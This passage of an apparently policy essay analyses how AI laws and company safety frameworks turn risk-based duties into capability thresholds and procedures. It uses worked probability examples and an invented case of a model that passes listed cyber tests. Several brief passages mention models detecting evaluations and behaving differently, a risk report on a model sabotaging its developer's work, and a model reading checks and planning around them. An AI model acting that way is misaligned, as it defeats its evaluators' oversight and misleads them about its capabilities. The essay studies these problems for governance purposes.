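|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Depends on compute and capability | Open-ended, so probability can matter | No stated limit, but the definition of risk includes probability |
| The Code | Depends on capability tiers, to which providers may add risk estimates | The provider links them to its tiers, and they must suit the risk | The provider decides, and must consider its estimate of probability |
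| California's SB 53 | Depends on the developer's capability thresholds | The developer's framework decides | The state sets no limit |
| Anthropic's earlier policy | Depends on capability thresholds | A package for each threshold | Yes, once the package is in place |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Depends on capability thresholds | A fixed minimum for some dangers, with stronger measures as recommendations | Anthropic decides, and explains its decision in a report |

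The two companies in the example would probably get different results under EU rules, mainly because their safeguards differ. Measure 4.1 requires tiers based on capabilities, so a provider could put both models in the same tier. The company with public weights would then struggle to show that its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. A signatory would also have to take account of a war that multiplied the number of attackers. But neither the Act nor the Code fixes the probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable, so two conscientious companies could reach opposite conclusions.

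In California, both companies would comply with SB 53 if they kept the promises in their published frameworks. The law's thresholds concern capability, and the state does not judge the risk that remains. New York's amended RAISE Act works in much the same way. The version the legislature first passed banned unreasonable risk, and under that ban a court could have treated the two companies differently.

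### The argument that probability will drop out

The case for expecting probability to lose its influence has four premises:

1. Officials can enforce a duty consistently only if someone outside the company can check whether the company has met it.
2. Outsiders can hardly ever check a claimed probability of catastrophe.
3. Outsiders can check what a model is able to do, by testing it.
4. Companies earn legal protection, or an easier time with regulators, by showing things that outsiders can check.

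If all four are true, companies will offer test results, officials will accept them, and the probability in the legal text will not affect anyone's decision.

The claim about checking probabilities has the best support. If neither company's model contributed to an attack for ten years, that record would be 99% likely at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and 99.99% likely at 1 in 100,000. It would therefore be little evidence for one estimate over the other, even though one is ten times the limit and the other is a tenth of it. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 model-years without an attack. The same problem makes it impractical to establish the safety of aviation software by testing.

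*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modeling, describes the same difficulty. Analysts can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models cover have not happened, and nobody has documented the near misses well.

Regulators can check an estimate of a disaster's probability without observing a disaster, though. In aviation and nuclear power they check the inputs, and the estimate in the example has three. Red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can test how often the safeguards fail. Researchers can measure how much a model helps by giving it to some volunteers and not others. No experiment can measure the third input, the 2% chance that a serious group tries. If people keep the two inputs they can test and set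 the third by convention, the result is a rule about both capabilities and safeguards. Such a rule would treat the two companies differently, but the war would not change what it requires.

The premise about enforcement is also weaker than it looks, because courts have long enforced the duty of reasonable care without measuring probabilities. But they usually do so after somebody has been hurt, and a developer about to release a model wants to know beforehand whether the release would meet the duty.

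Most existing legal protections depend on something other than good test results. The Texas defense and the repealed Colorado law both concern risk-management programs. The AI Office's first questions included how companies secure their models and what access they give outside evaluators. Regulators turned to lists of objectives when they could not check failure rates for aviation software, and they added a fixed floor when they distrusted banks' own estimates. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect probability to lose influence, but not to assume that capability will always replace it.

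### What company frameworks contain

Developers' practice supports the argument up to a point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026) reviewed each stage of companies' risk management and found that they most often use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These thresholds mainly reflect whether a harm is possible, and often leave out how likely it is and what attackers are doing. Companies also use the thresholds differently. Meta halts a release if a model crosses certain thresholds, while Anthropic and OpenAI use them to decide which safeguards a model needs.

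The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It graded the frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A definite commitment earned a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did the rest, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

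Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria closest to a risk-based duty concern "risk tolerance", the most risk a company is willing to accept.

| What the graders looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| A limit on acceptable risk (combined score) | Meta 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, nearly all others below 10% |
| A limit described in words | Eight companies scored 25% or more |
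| A limit that combines severity with probability | No company scored above 10% |
| Capability thresholds stated in numbers | Eight companies scored 10% or less |
| Monitoring of outside changes, such as attackers' abilities | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25%, all others 10% or less |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | No company scored above 10% |

OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figure is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept. A company that has not chosen a limit cannot tell whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is too high.

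Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written, and checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. They describe their criteria as aspirational, and SaferAI had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. A different team might well have scored the companies differently. But it is fairly easy to see whether a document contains a probability, and none of the 12 combined a probability with a level of harm to set a limit.

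The same table shows that most companies have not adopted precise rules about capability either. Many thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", with no definition of how much uplift is meaningful. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found similar wording in companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. Companies treat these thresholds as yes-or-no lines, but words such as "significant" and "reasonably" leave their position unclear. One OpenAI threshold, for instance, covers models that can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".

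A few thresholds are more exact. The AI developer Magic asks whether its model would make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. In an early framework, OpenAI proposed to treat a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. In most frameworks, then, capability has replaced probability, but the duty is still a standard because someone has to judge what counts as meaningful help, much as they would have to judge what counts as an unreasonable risk.

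Companies adopted the capability thresholds in these frameworks voluntarily, before the laws existed, so the frameworks also don't show that a risk-based duty has already turned into a capability rule. The drafting of the EU Code is better evidence, because it began with a duty about risk and ended with capability as the only required element of every tier.

### When the answer depends on competitors

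Some frameworks also depend on what other companies have done. Anthropic's earlier policy and OpenAI's framework both allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that one more dangerous model would add little to the danger. These were not pure capability rules, because two models with the same capabilities could require different safeguards depending on what else was available.

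Measuring only the added risk can let the total risk build up, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a "boiling frog" dynamic. Suppose that every new model must add less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack, compared with the models already on sale. Ten releases, each just under the limit, could together add almost 1 in 1,000 without any developer breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies measure added risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

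Koessler and colleagues agree that the added risk is usually the right thing to measure when AI makes an existing danger worse. But they note that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include current AI systems. If each company could also include the models it expects from its competitors, it might behave recklessly because it expected the others to do so. A probability limit therefore needs a fixed baseline as well as a number.

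### How the frameworks have changed

Anthropic has changed its approach the most, and in more than one direction. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which Williams and Freund expect every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) describes them in its public changelog as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". They cover both the overall risk and the amount that Anthropic's own models add, and in them the company explains why it is going ahead, which brings probability back into the final decision.

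But the estimate does not have to stay below a fixed limit. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. The new version drops this commitment because, Anthropic argues, less responsible companies could take the lead if it paused and others did not. Anthropic could therefore conclude in a Risk Report that the risk across the industry is too high and still defend a release. Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the change but came to see it more favorably, think such a report would attract less attention than a pause.

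Capability thresholds still determine some safeguards in the new policy. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It now presents several stronger measures, such as protecting models from theft by governments, as recommendations to the whole industry. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's "fundamental design principle".

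Besides the policy, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its legal obligations. Its tiers for cyberattacks refer to how novel, persistent and automated an attack would be. These features describe what a model can do more than how likely anyone is to use it for such an attack.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both updated their frameworks in 2025 and kept capability thresholds. Google's threshold for cyberattacks is worded more like a risk threshold, since it refers to help sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, but Google gives no number for either, so a reader cannot work out which models would cross the threshold. Google also set levels for the danger that a model might pursue its own goals, but it described them as exploratory and attached no test of acceptable risk to them.

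### Turning probability into capability on purpose

Koessler and colleagues want a chosen level of acceptable risk to guide where capability thresholds are set, so they would not regard the use of those thresholds as a failure. A risk model connects the risk level to the thresholds by tracing the steps from a capability to a harm.

Under the law in the example, the regulator can work backwards from the limit on added risk to find the largest permitted increase, *u*, in a serious group's chance of success. With public weights, the added risk is 0.02 × 1 × *u*, so *u* can be at most 0.5 percentage points. With vetted access, it is 0.02 × 0.01 × *u*, so *u* can be as high as 50 percentage points. The regulator could then publish two capability thresholds, a strict one for models with public weights and a lenient one for models behind tight controls. Developers would only have to test their models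 and check which threshold applied.

These thresholds would be equivalent to the risk threshold as long as the other estimates stayed accurate. If the yearly chance of an attempt doubled to 4%, both thresholds would have to halve, to 0.25 and 25 points. A regulator could make this change in an afternoon if it still had the calculation behind the thresholds, but without that calculation it would not know that they were out of date.

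So whether conversion does any harm depends largely on whether someone records the original limit and revisits the calculation. When SaferAI graded companies, hardly any did so. Stelling and colleagues found no company that documented how it chose its risk tolerance. None scored above 50% for showing that its thresholds and safeguards together kept the risk below that tolerance. Google scored highest, for explaining why models with certain capabilities need stronger protection from theft.

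Koessler and colleagues also recommend that risk estimates inform the thresholds without determining them. A company might estimate that one of its thresholds allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because it distrusts the estimate or because the capability has large benefits. This flexibility is sensible if the estimates are poor, but it also gives a company an easy way to ignore an estimate it dislikes, which is one of the things a limit chosen in advance is supposed to prevent.

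Choosing the limit would be difficult too. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

### Whether better risk models could keep probability alive

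Probabilities may become easier to check as methods improve. Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on cyber threats, propose Bayesian networks, which doctors and engineers already use to reason about uncertain causes. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it, and new evidence about one variable changes the estimates for others.

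Jackson and colleagues use phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, as their case study. A very small network for phishing, with invented numbers, might have three variables:

- **Access:** A gang gets to use the model with a probability of 90% if the weights are public and 5% if access is vetted.
- **Quality:** The gang writes an expert-level message 60% of the time with the model and 10% of the time without it.
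- **Success:** An expert-level message fools its target 2% of the time, and an ordinary one 0.5% of the time.

With public weights, the chance of an expert-level message is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 55%. The chance that a message succeeds is then 0.55 × 2% + 0.45 × 0.5%, or about 1.33%. With vetted access it is about 0.69%, and with no model it is 0.65%. The public model therefore adds 18 times as much risk as the vetted one, although both are equally good at writing messages.

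If email companies introduced a filter that halved the success of expert-level messages, the risk added by the public model would fall by two-thirds. Whether a model met a legal limit on the output of such a network would depend on both safeguards and changes in the outside world.

A different method, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, begins with specific scenarios. As Jackson and colleagues explain in the workshop paper, analysts estimate how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much damage they do. The starting figures come from past records. Experts then use an AI model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, to estimate how much the model changes each figure. A computer simulation combines the estimates into a range for the yearly damage.

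Quantitative modeling can estimate damage in dollars, but a duty based on that estimate may still depend only on capability. In the main application so far, to cyberattacks, benchmark scores are the chief evidence about each AI model. If analysts change only the scores from one model to the next, two models with equal scores will get the same damage estimate, and a limit on that estimate would be a capability rule expressed in dollars. To avoid this, analysts would have to enter each model's safeguards and users separately. *Risk Tiers*, by Caputo and colleagues, also proposes defining limits by quantitative modeling, with the aim of showing what risks a system actually poses and not merely whether a harmful capability exists.

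One of several obstacles the workshop experts identified is that most current risk models assume that the steps of an attack are independent. But an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. When an attack needs two steps, each with a 10% chance of success, the overall chance is 1% if the steps are independent and 10% if they always succeed or fail together. Adding the missing connections takes a lot of work, because a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs to consider, and one with ten has 45.

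Another obstacle is that enforcing a limit requires an upper bound on the risk, and analysts can model only some of the ways a catastrophe might happen, so their total may be a lower bound. A developer could honestly calculate a risk of 1 in 20,000 from the scenarios it had studied while the true figure was above 1 in 10,000. Comparisons are more promising, according to the workshop paper, because two models can give different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. Probability may therefore remain in use longer for choosing safeguards than for deciding when they are required.

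Even with a good method, the company would have an incentive to choose favorable inputs. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps. For a biological attack, one might consider how an attacker gets the idea and another how they obtain the material. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to aim for a particular total. Regulators would still need enough expertise to examine the estimates, and perhaps to make their own.

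### Problems with testing capabilities

Capability tests are easier to repeat than probability estimates, but it is not always clear what they measure. The workshop participants worried that models have begun to detect when they are being tested, which could make their behavior in tests a poor guide to their behavior in use. They also mentioned that some developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that some benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate one model from another. Two models might both score 98% on an old test but differ greatly in how much they could help an attacker.

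One capability threshold in Anthropic's earlier policy was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Difficulty in measuring a capability therefore led Anthropic to write more about risk, which is the opposite of what the argument for conversion predicts.

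The threshold that replaced it also needed explaining. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers, but in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

Capability thresholds can create the same temptation as risk thresholds. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company that might understate the probability of catastrophe might also be slow to find a dangerous capability. Outsiders can catch this more easily in a capability test than in a probability estimate, if they have enough access to run the test themselves.

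Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. For example, whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends heavily on who uses it and how.

### Hardening into process instead

If outsiders have trouble checking both probabilities and capabilities, they can still check whether a company followed its procedures. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy included the admission that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Nobody could measure the probability of a catastrophe with anything like that precision. (The company then extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed tests.)

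The newer versions of Anthropic's policy contain many commitments of this kind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has separate sections on the timing of Risk Reports, the procedures for them, what the company may redact and how it selects outside reviewers. If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because it would add little to the risk others have already created, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in its governance, must approve the report. An outside party checks every year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments.

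SaferAI's grading points the same way. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 75% for governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, but only 39% for analyzing and evaluating risk. Companies can borrow governance arrangements from banks and airlines, whereas methods for estimating AI risk are still new. Median scores were low for both, at 20% for governance and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, so it is too early to say that process rules have prevailed.

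Still, they fit the laws better than a pure capability rule does. The Code specifies the steps a provider must take much more exactly than the limits it must respect, and SB 53 enforces promises developers write themselves. On present evidence, capability is likely to determine when a company must take extra care, and whether it has taken enough is likely to depend on the procedures it followed. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe would mostly appear in the reports.

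A duty that hardened into purely procedural requirements would not be a de facto capability rule, because compliance would not depend on capability either. The company with public weights could comply by testing its model on schedule, estimating the yearly risk of an attack at 1 in 1,000, and submitting a complete report on time that explained why it was going ahead.

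## What is gained and lost when a duty hardens, and can it be kept open?

A hardened duty is easy for companies to follow and cheap for regulators to check, but a company may meet every listed requirement and still release a dangerous model. Writers on frontier AI disagree about how early lawmakers should accept that risk and how much careful drafting can reduce it.

### Principles first, rules later

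In *From Principles to Rules*, Jonas Schuett and four colleagues advise lawmakers to start with broad duties, such as reducing the risks of frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers met those duties, and governments would urgently build the expertise to judge the results. The requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged.

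Schuett and colleagues consider each requirement in a law separately. They ask what is the most specific it should be, and then whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. A requirement can be specific if people understand the risk and know what behavior would reduce it. The case for detail is also stronger if companies badly need certainty, or if their interests differ sharply from the public's. The detail should come from a body that has the expertise and can revise its work quickly. A standards body that industry dominates should write less of it, especially if the regulator cannot supervise the result.

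They applied these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper, and the results varied by practice. A requirement to have a policy on dangerous capabilities should stay broad for now, because experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities. The law could describe the policy's purpose and main parts without setting the thresholds. Requirements to report information can already be specific, since governments know roughly what they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Security requirements belong in between. The right precautions depend on each company's systems, but national security experts have long experience guarding against spies and could help regulators write the requirements.

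This approach would turn reporting duties into fixed rules early and leave capability thresholds open until later. The EU Code similarly sets exact deadlines for incident reports but lets companies set their own thresholds.

The advice rests on seven assumptions from 2024, labeled A to G. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), an article about the decisions behind developers' safety claims, provides some of the recent evidence on them.

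| Assumption | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A. People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly | Still holds. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, as Martino Lena notes |
| B. Many safety practices are new | Partly holds. Companies now follow similar steps, but still decide for themselves when a test is conclusive |
| C. Developers are best placed to invent better practices | Probably holds, partly because they control access. Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release |
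| D. Developers' interests differ from the public's | Holds, with more evidence than in 2024 |
| E. Regulators lack expertise and information | Partly holds. The AI Office can now demand documents and test models, but its evaluation team is small |
| F. Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules | Largely untested. The AI Office has published no decision on whether a company's safeguards were adequate |
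| G. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Probably holds for the largest, less clearly for newer ones |

Assumption D is the hardest to turn into advice. If companies cut corners, lawmakers may not want to let them interpret a broad principle, but they may also look for loopholes in a detailed rule. Schuett and colleagues don't say which danger is greater. They would accept more rules sooner if adequate safeguards existed, if outsiders could improve those safeguards as well as developers can, and if certainty were a central aim.

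American nuclear regulation moved the other way, from detailed rules toward broader principles. Its regulators could start with rules because the military had developed the technology, so the government initially knew more than industry. With frontier AI, companies have most of the knowledge.

### The case for binding rules now

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses companies' behavior to argue for a different conclusion, that principles are necessary but "ultimately insufficient". It reports that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no outside requirement prevented this. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause fits that description.

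ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) also describes how the government has intervened without written rules. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. By August, according to the paper, the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Montana's drivers similarly complained that nobody would tell them the speed limit. Where officials already intervene case by case, written rules may give companies more freedom than they have now.

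Under ARI's plan, a federal regulator would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The plan covers companies that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Each framework would address weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. Its thresholds would have to refer to "model behavior or evaluation results". ARI would write capability thresholds into the law explicitly, instead of waiting for a risk-based duty to harden into them.

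Government examiners would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private auditors might eventually help check whether developers followed their frameworks, but they would never judge whether the frameworks were good enough.

Like Schuett and colleagues, ARI wants government experts with close access to developers and expects the requirements to become more detailed over time. They differ mainly on whether a regulator can write adequate minimum requirements yet. ARI's regulator would draw on developers' published commitments, government testing and independent research. Many of those commitments still use vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift", so the regulator would have to work out much of the precise wording itself.

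*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests a middle position for Britain, with an open duty not to impose intolerable risks on society and a regulator that can adapt the requirements so they don't become rigid.

Others fear that early rules would hold back competition. *Position* (2026) favors technical standards but summarizes critics' concern that standards slow innovation and protect established companies. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) warns that compliance costs could accumulate under state rules. ARI's spending threshold partly addresses this objection by exempting small developers. It helps less when a company has just crossed the threshold and must build a compliance department while competing with Google. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) accepts that lighter rules for less capable models and shared supervisory services would reduce that company's disadvantage but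 not eliminate it.

### Weighing the gains and losses

The gain companies mention most is certainty. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court*, argues that federal standards would give innovators the confidence to invest. But a rule can look more certain than it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a limit on training compute leaves open. One is whether repeated work counts twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. If it does, a company that needed 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and had to repeat a fifth of them would reach 1.08 × 10²⁶, exceeding a limit of 10²⁶ that it would otherwise have stayed under.

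Common rules would also make companies easier to compare. Martino Lena reports that when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes because it assumed the model could do the tasks it refused. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25, it scores 65% by this method but 40% if refusals count as failures. The same model would then exceed a 50% threshold at a company that used the first method but not at one that used the second.

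A regulator could quite easily settle how to count refusals. Prescribing the whole test is riskier because the best way to draw out a model's abilities can differ between models, so a uniform procedure might understate what some of them can do.

Enforcement takes less work when an official can compare a test score with a limit instead of assessing a company's whole argument for safety. But this is a real gain only if passing the test still indicates that the product is safe. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. American law also banned such software, so Volkswagen was breaking the law even though its cars passed.

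AI test results can also be misleading when developers tune models to benchmarks or when models detect that they are being tested. *Who Can Say No?* describes frontier AI as "a checked system that can read the check and plan around it". Regulators can keep some tests secret and change them often, but companies then lose some of the certainty the rules were supposed to provide. ARI would combine tests, which can reveal that a company ignored a threshold, with inspections, which can reveal that it never ran the test.

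Box-ticking is harder to blame on rules alone. A company can write an empty justification as easily as it can tick a box, and Black's paradoxes describe firms that turned broad principles into routine paperwork.

The evidence that rules go out of date is stronger. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability by using extra computation when answering questions. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly not have been covered.

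ARI would have the regulator review its compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updates would be enough, because nobody has found a property of models that works better as a trigger. They would cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research or computation, and regulate more of what those companies do. ARI's spending test borrows part of that approach, but a company must also meet the compute threshold to be covered.

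Industry may also end up writing the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* observes that OpenAI published a complete proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, in June 2026 while Washington was still looking for an approach. Legislators with little time have good reason to start from a finished draft. OpenAI's blueprint itself states that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. ARI wants developers to contribute evidence but not write the requirements.

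Keeping the duty broad doesn't solve this problem, though, because each company then supplies the detail for itself, as it does under the EU Code.

### A company that passes every test

Legislators can keep a duty partly open in several ways after a regulator has published a list. The following invented case shows how these methods differ.

Suppose a law requires developers to keep the risk of cyberattacks acceptable. The regulator has published a list of tests, and a developer that passes them all gets a safe harbor. Under one test, a model can be released if it completes no more than 5 of 20 simulated attacks. A model from one developer, Ashdown, completes 3 and passes every other test. A week before the release, an engineer lets 50 copies of the model share notes and work together, and they complete 14 of the 20. The list covers only single copies. The engineer writes a memo to her manager.

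**Scheduled review or expiry.** A law can require the regulator to revise the list at fixed intervals, or it can lapse unless the legislature renews it. ARI's plan has both a regular review of the requirements and an end date nine years after enactment. These measures would probably extend the tests to teams of copies eventually, but Ashdown can release its model next week.

Reviews can also be slow. In 2026, nine years after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London, the Building Safety Regulator was still consulting on changes to England's fire safety guidance. Its *Review of Approved Document B* left two of the Grenfell inquiry's recommendations to a continuing review. Legislators can also weaken the timetable, as California's did when they replaced SB 813's yearly review with a "regular" one. An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, but if they miss it, the whole duty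 may lapse.

ARI adds that the requirements must never provide a smaller margin of safety than before. This would stop a regulator from quietly relaxing them. But a regulator that replaced one kind of safeguard with another could not tell which gave the larger margin without some estimate of risk.

ARI proposes an emergency power for dangers that cannot wait for a review. Senior officials could halt a release at once, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This power could stop Ashdown if someone sent the memo to the government in time and one experiment counted as enough evidence. Officials might also hesitate to use it. *Who Can Say No?* recommends recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act, because banking supervisors have often failed to use the powers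 they had.

An **"equivalent or better" clause** lets a company replace a listed measure with another that is at least as safe, as the EU Code does for security precautions. This protects a company that has found a better method and can prove it is better. It does not address Ashdown's case, because Ashdown has passed the listed tests and does not want to substitute one it would fail.

Under a **comply or explain** system, such as Britain's corporate governance code for listed companies, a company either follows each provision or explains why it does not. The explanations can become formulaic, and the system only works if investors or regulators read them critically. Ashdown complied with every provision, so it would have nothing to explain. A stricter version would make every company explain why following the provisions was enough in its case. Ashdown would then have to mention the memo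 or mislead the regulator.

### When the general duty survives the list

A legislature can also keep the original duty in force for those who pass the tests. American workplace safety law has done this since 1970. Employers must obey specific limits and also keep their workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury.

The two obligations required different things at a Michigan factory where General Dynamics built battle tanks. Workers cleaned oil out of the tanks with freon, a solvent whose fumes can displace the oxygen in a closed space. The Justice Department's *General Dynamics Land Systems, Inc. v. International Union* (1987), a brief to the US Supreme Court, recounts that a regulation limited average exposure to 1,000 parts per million over eight hours but set no limit for short exposures. A worker who spent ten minutes at 40,000 parts per million and the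 rest of the shift in clean air would have averaged about 833, within the limit, although even 2,500 parts per million can affect the nervous system.

Several workers passed out. An administrative judge dismissed the charge under the general duty because a specific limit already covered freon. In 1987 a federal appeals court disagreed. It held that obeying a specific limit does not satisfy the general duty if the employer knows the limit will not protect its workers from a particular hazard.

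An idea from the philosophy of sport helps explain why knowledge should matter so much. In *Let 'em Play*, Berman (2011) studied how officials apply the rules of games. A related post on The Volokh Conspiracy, also titled *Let ’em Play*, uses the example of a tennis serve. The ball must land inside a marked box, which is naturally a rule because hitting a precise target is part of the skill. The server's foot must also stay off the baseline. That requirement may only be meant to stop players from starting unreasonably far forward, but umpires can't debate what is reasonable on every serve. The post calls this second kind of norm a "rulified standard", a standard written as a rule for practical reasons.

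Once a standard has hardened into a rule, officials should normally enforce it as written, because otherwise there was no point in making it a rule. They may set it aside if enforcing it would have unusually bad consequences and ignoring it in that case would do little harm to predictability and the other benefits of a clear rule.

The freon limit was a standard that had hardened into a rule, and so is the list of tests that Ashdown passed. Setting the rule aside in these cases exposes a company that followed it to liability. This is harsher than excusing a tennis player who broke a rule, so it needs a stronger justification. There is one in Ashdown's case, because relying on the list could lead to a wave of cyberattacks, and the company can hardly claim to be surprised when its own memo shows that it knew what the tests had missed. A developer that had no such warning would have a fair complaint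 if the regulator punished it for trusting the official list.

Enforcement of the surviving duty can still be slow and weak. The final decision in the freon case, *Secretary of Labor v. General Dynamics Land System Division, Inc*, came in September 1991, eight years after the last of the accidents behind the charge. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears disputes over federal workplace safety charges, upheld the charge but did not find the violation willful, because the company had made some attempt to reduce the danger. The penalty was $900, a tenth of what the government had first proposed. The specific limit was no easier to enforce, since the government failed to prove that General Dynamics had exceeded it.

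To win under the general duty, the government had to prove that a hazard existed, that the company or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to cause death or serious injury, and that a practical remedy was available. Under a similar law, Ashdown's memo would be strong evidence of recognition, and vetted access might be a practical remedy. Likelihood would be much harder to prove, because General Dynamics' workers had already collapsed, whereas nobody has yet used a team of Ashdown's models to attack anything. Under the surviving duty, the government would therefore have to address the question of probability that the list was meant to avoid.

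### Knowledge and disclosure

**Losing the safe harbor.** A narrower device keeps the list but withdraws its protection from a company that knows of a serious danger the tests don't cover. Ashdown could still release its model, but if criminals used teams of copies to attack a hospital, the company could not rely on its test results to avoid liability. The victims or the state would still have to prove that Ashdown had broken the underlying duty.

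This gives companies a reason not to look for dangers the rules don't cover. If Ashdown's managers had forbidden experiments beyond the list, they would have remained ignorant and kept their protection. A legislature can reduce the temptation by withdrawing the safe harbor from companies that should have known of such dangers, or by requiring companies to search for them. It can also protect employees who report them, as ARI proposes.

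ARI would avoid the problem by offering no safe harbor, so passing an examination would create neither immunity nor a presumption against liability. This is easier when the requirements are compulsory, because fewer companies would follow a voluntary list that gave them no legal protection.

**Disclosing the judgments behind a safety claim.** Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers make choices that science alone cannot settle, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The AI Office would not prescribe these choices, but developers would explain them, and officials could compare them across companies and challenge the unusual ones.

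Ashdown would then have to explain why it tested only single copies. An official who knew that competitors tested teams might ask for the missing result before the release, and a false answer would be easier to punish than a bad judgment about risk. But disclosure alone would not stop Ashdown from releasing the model. And if the AI Office's form did not ask how many copies took part in the test, Ashdown could complete it truthfully without disclosing the memo.
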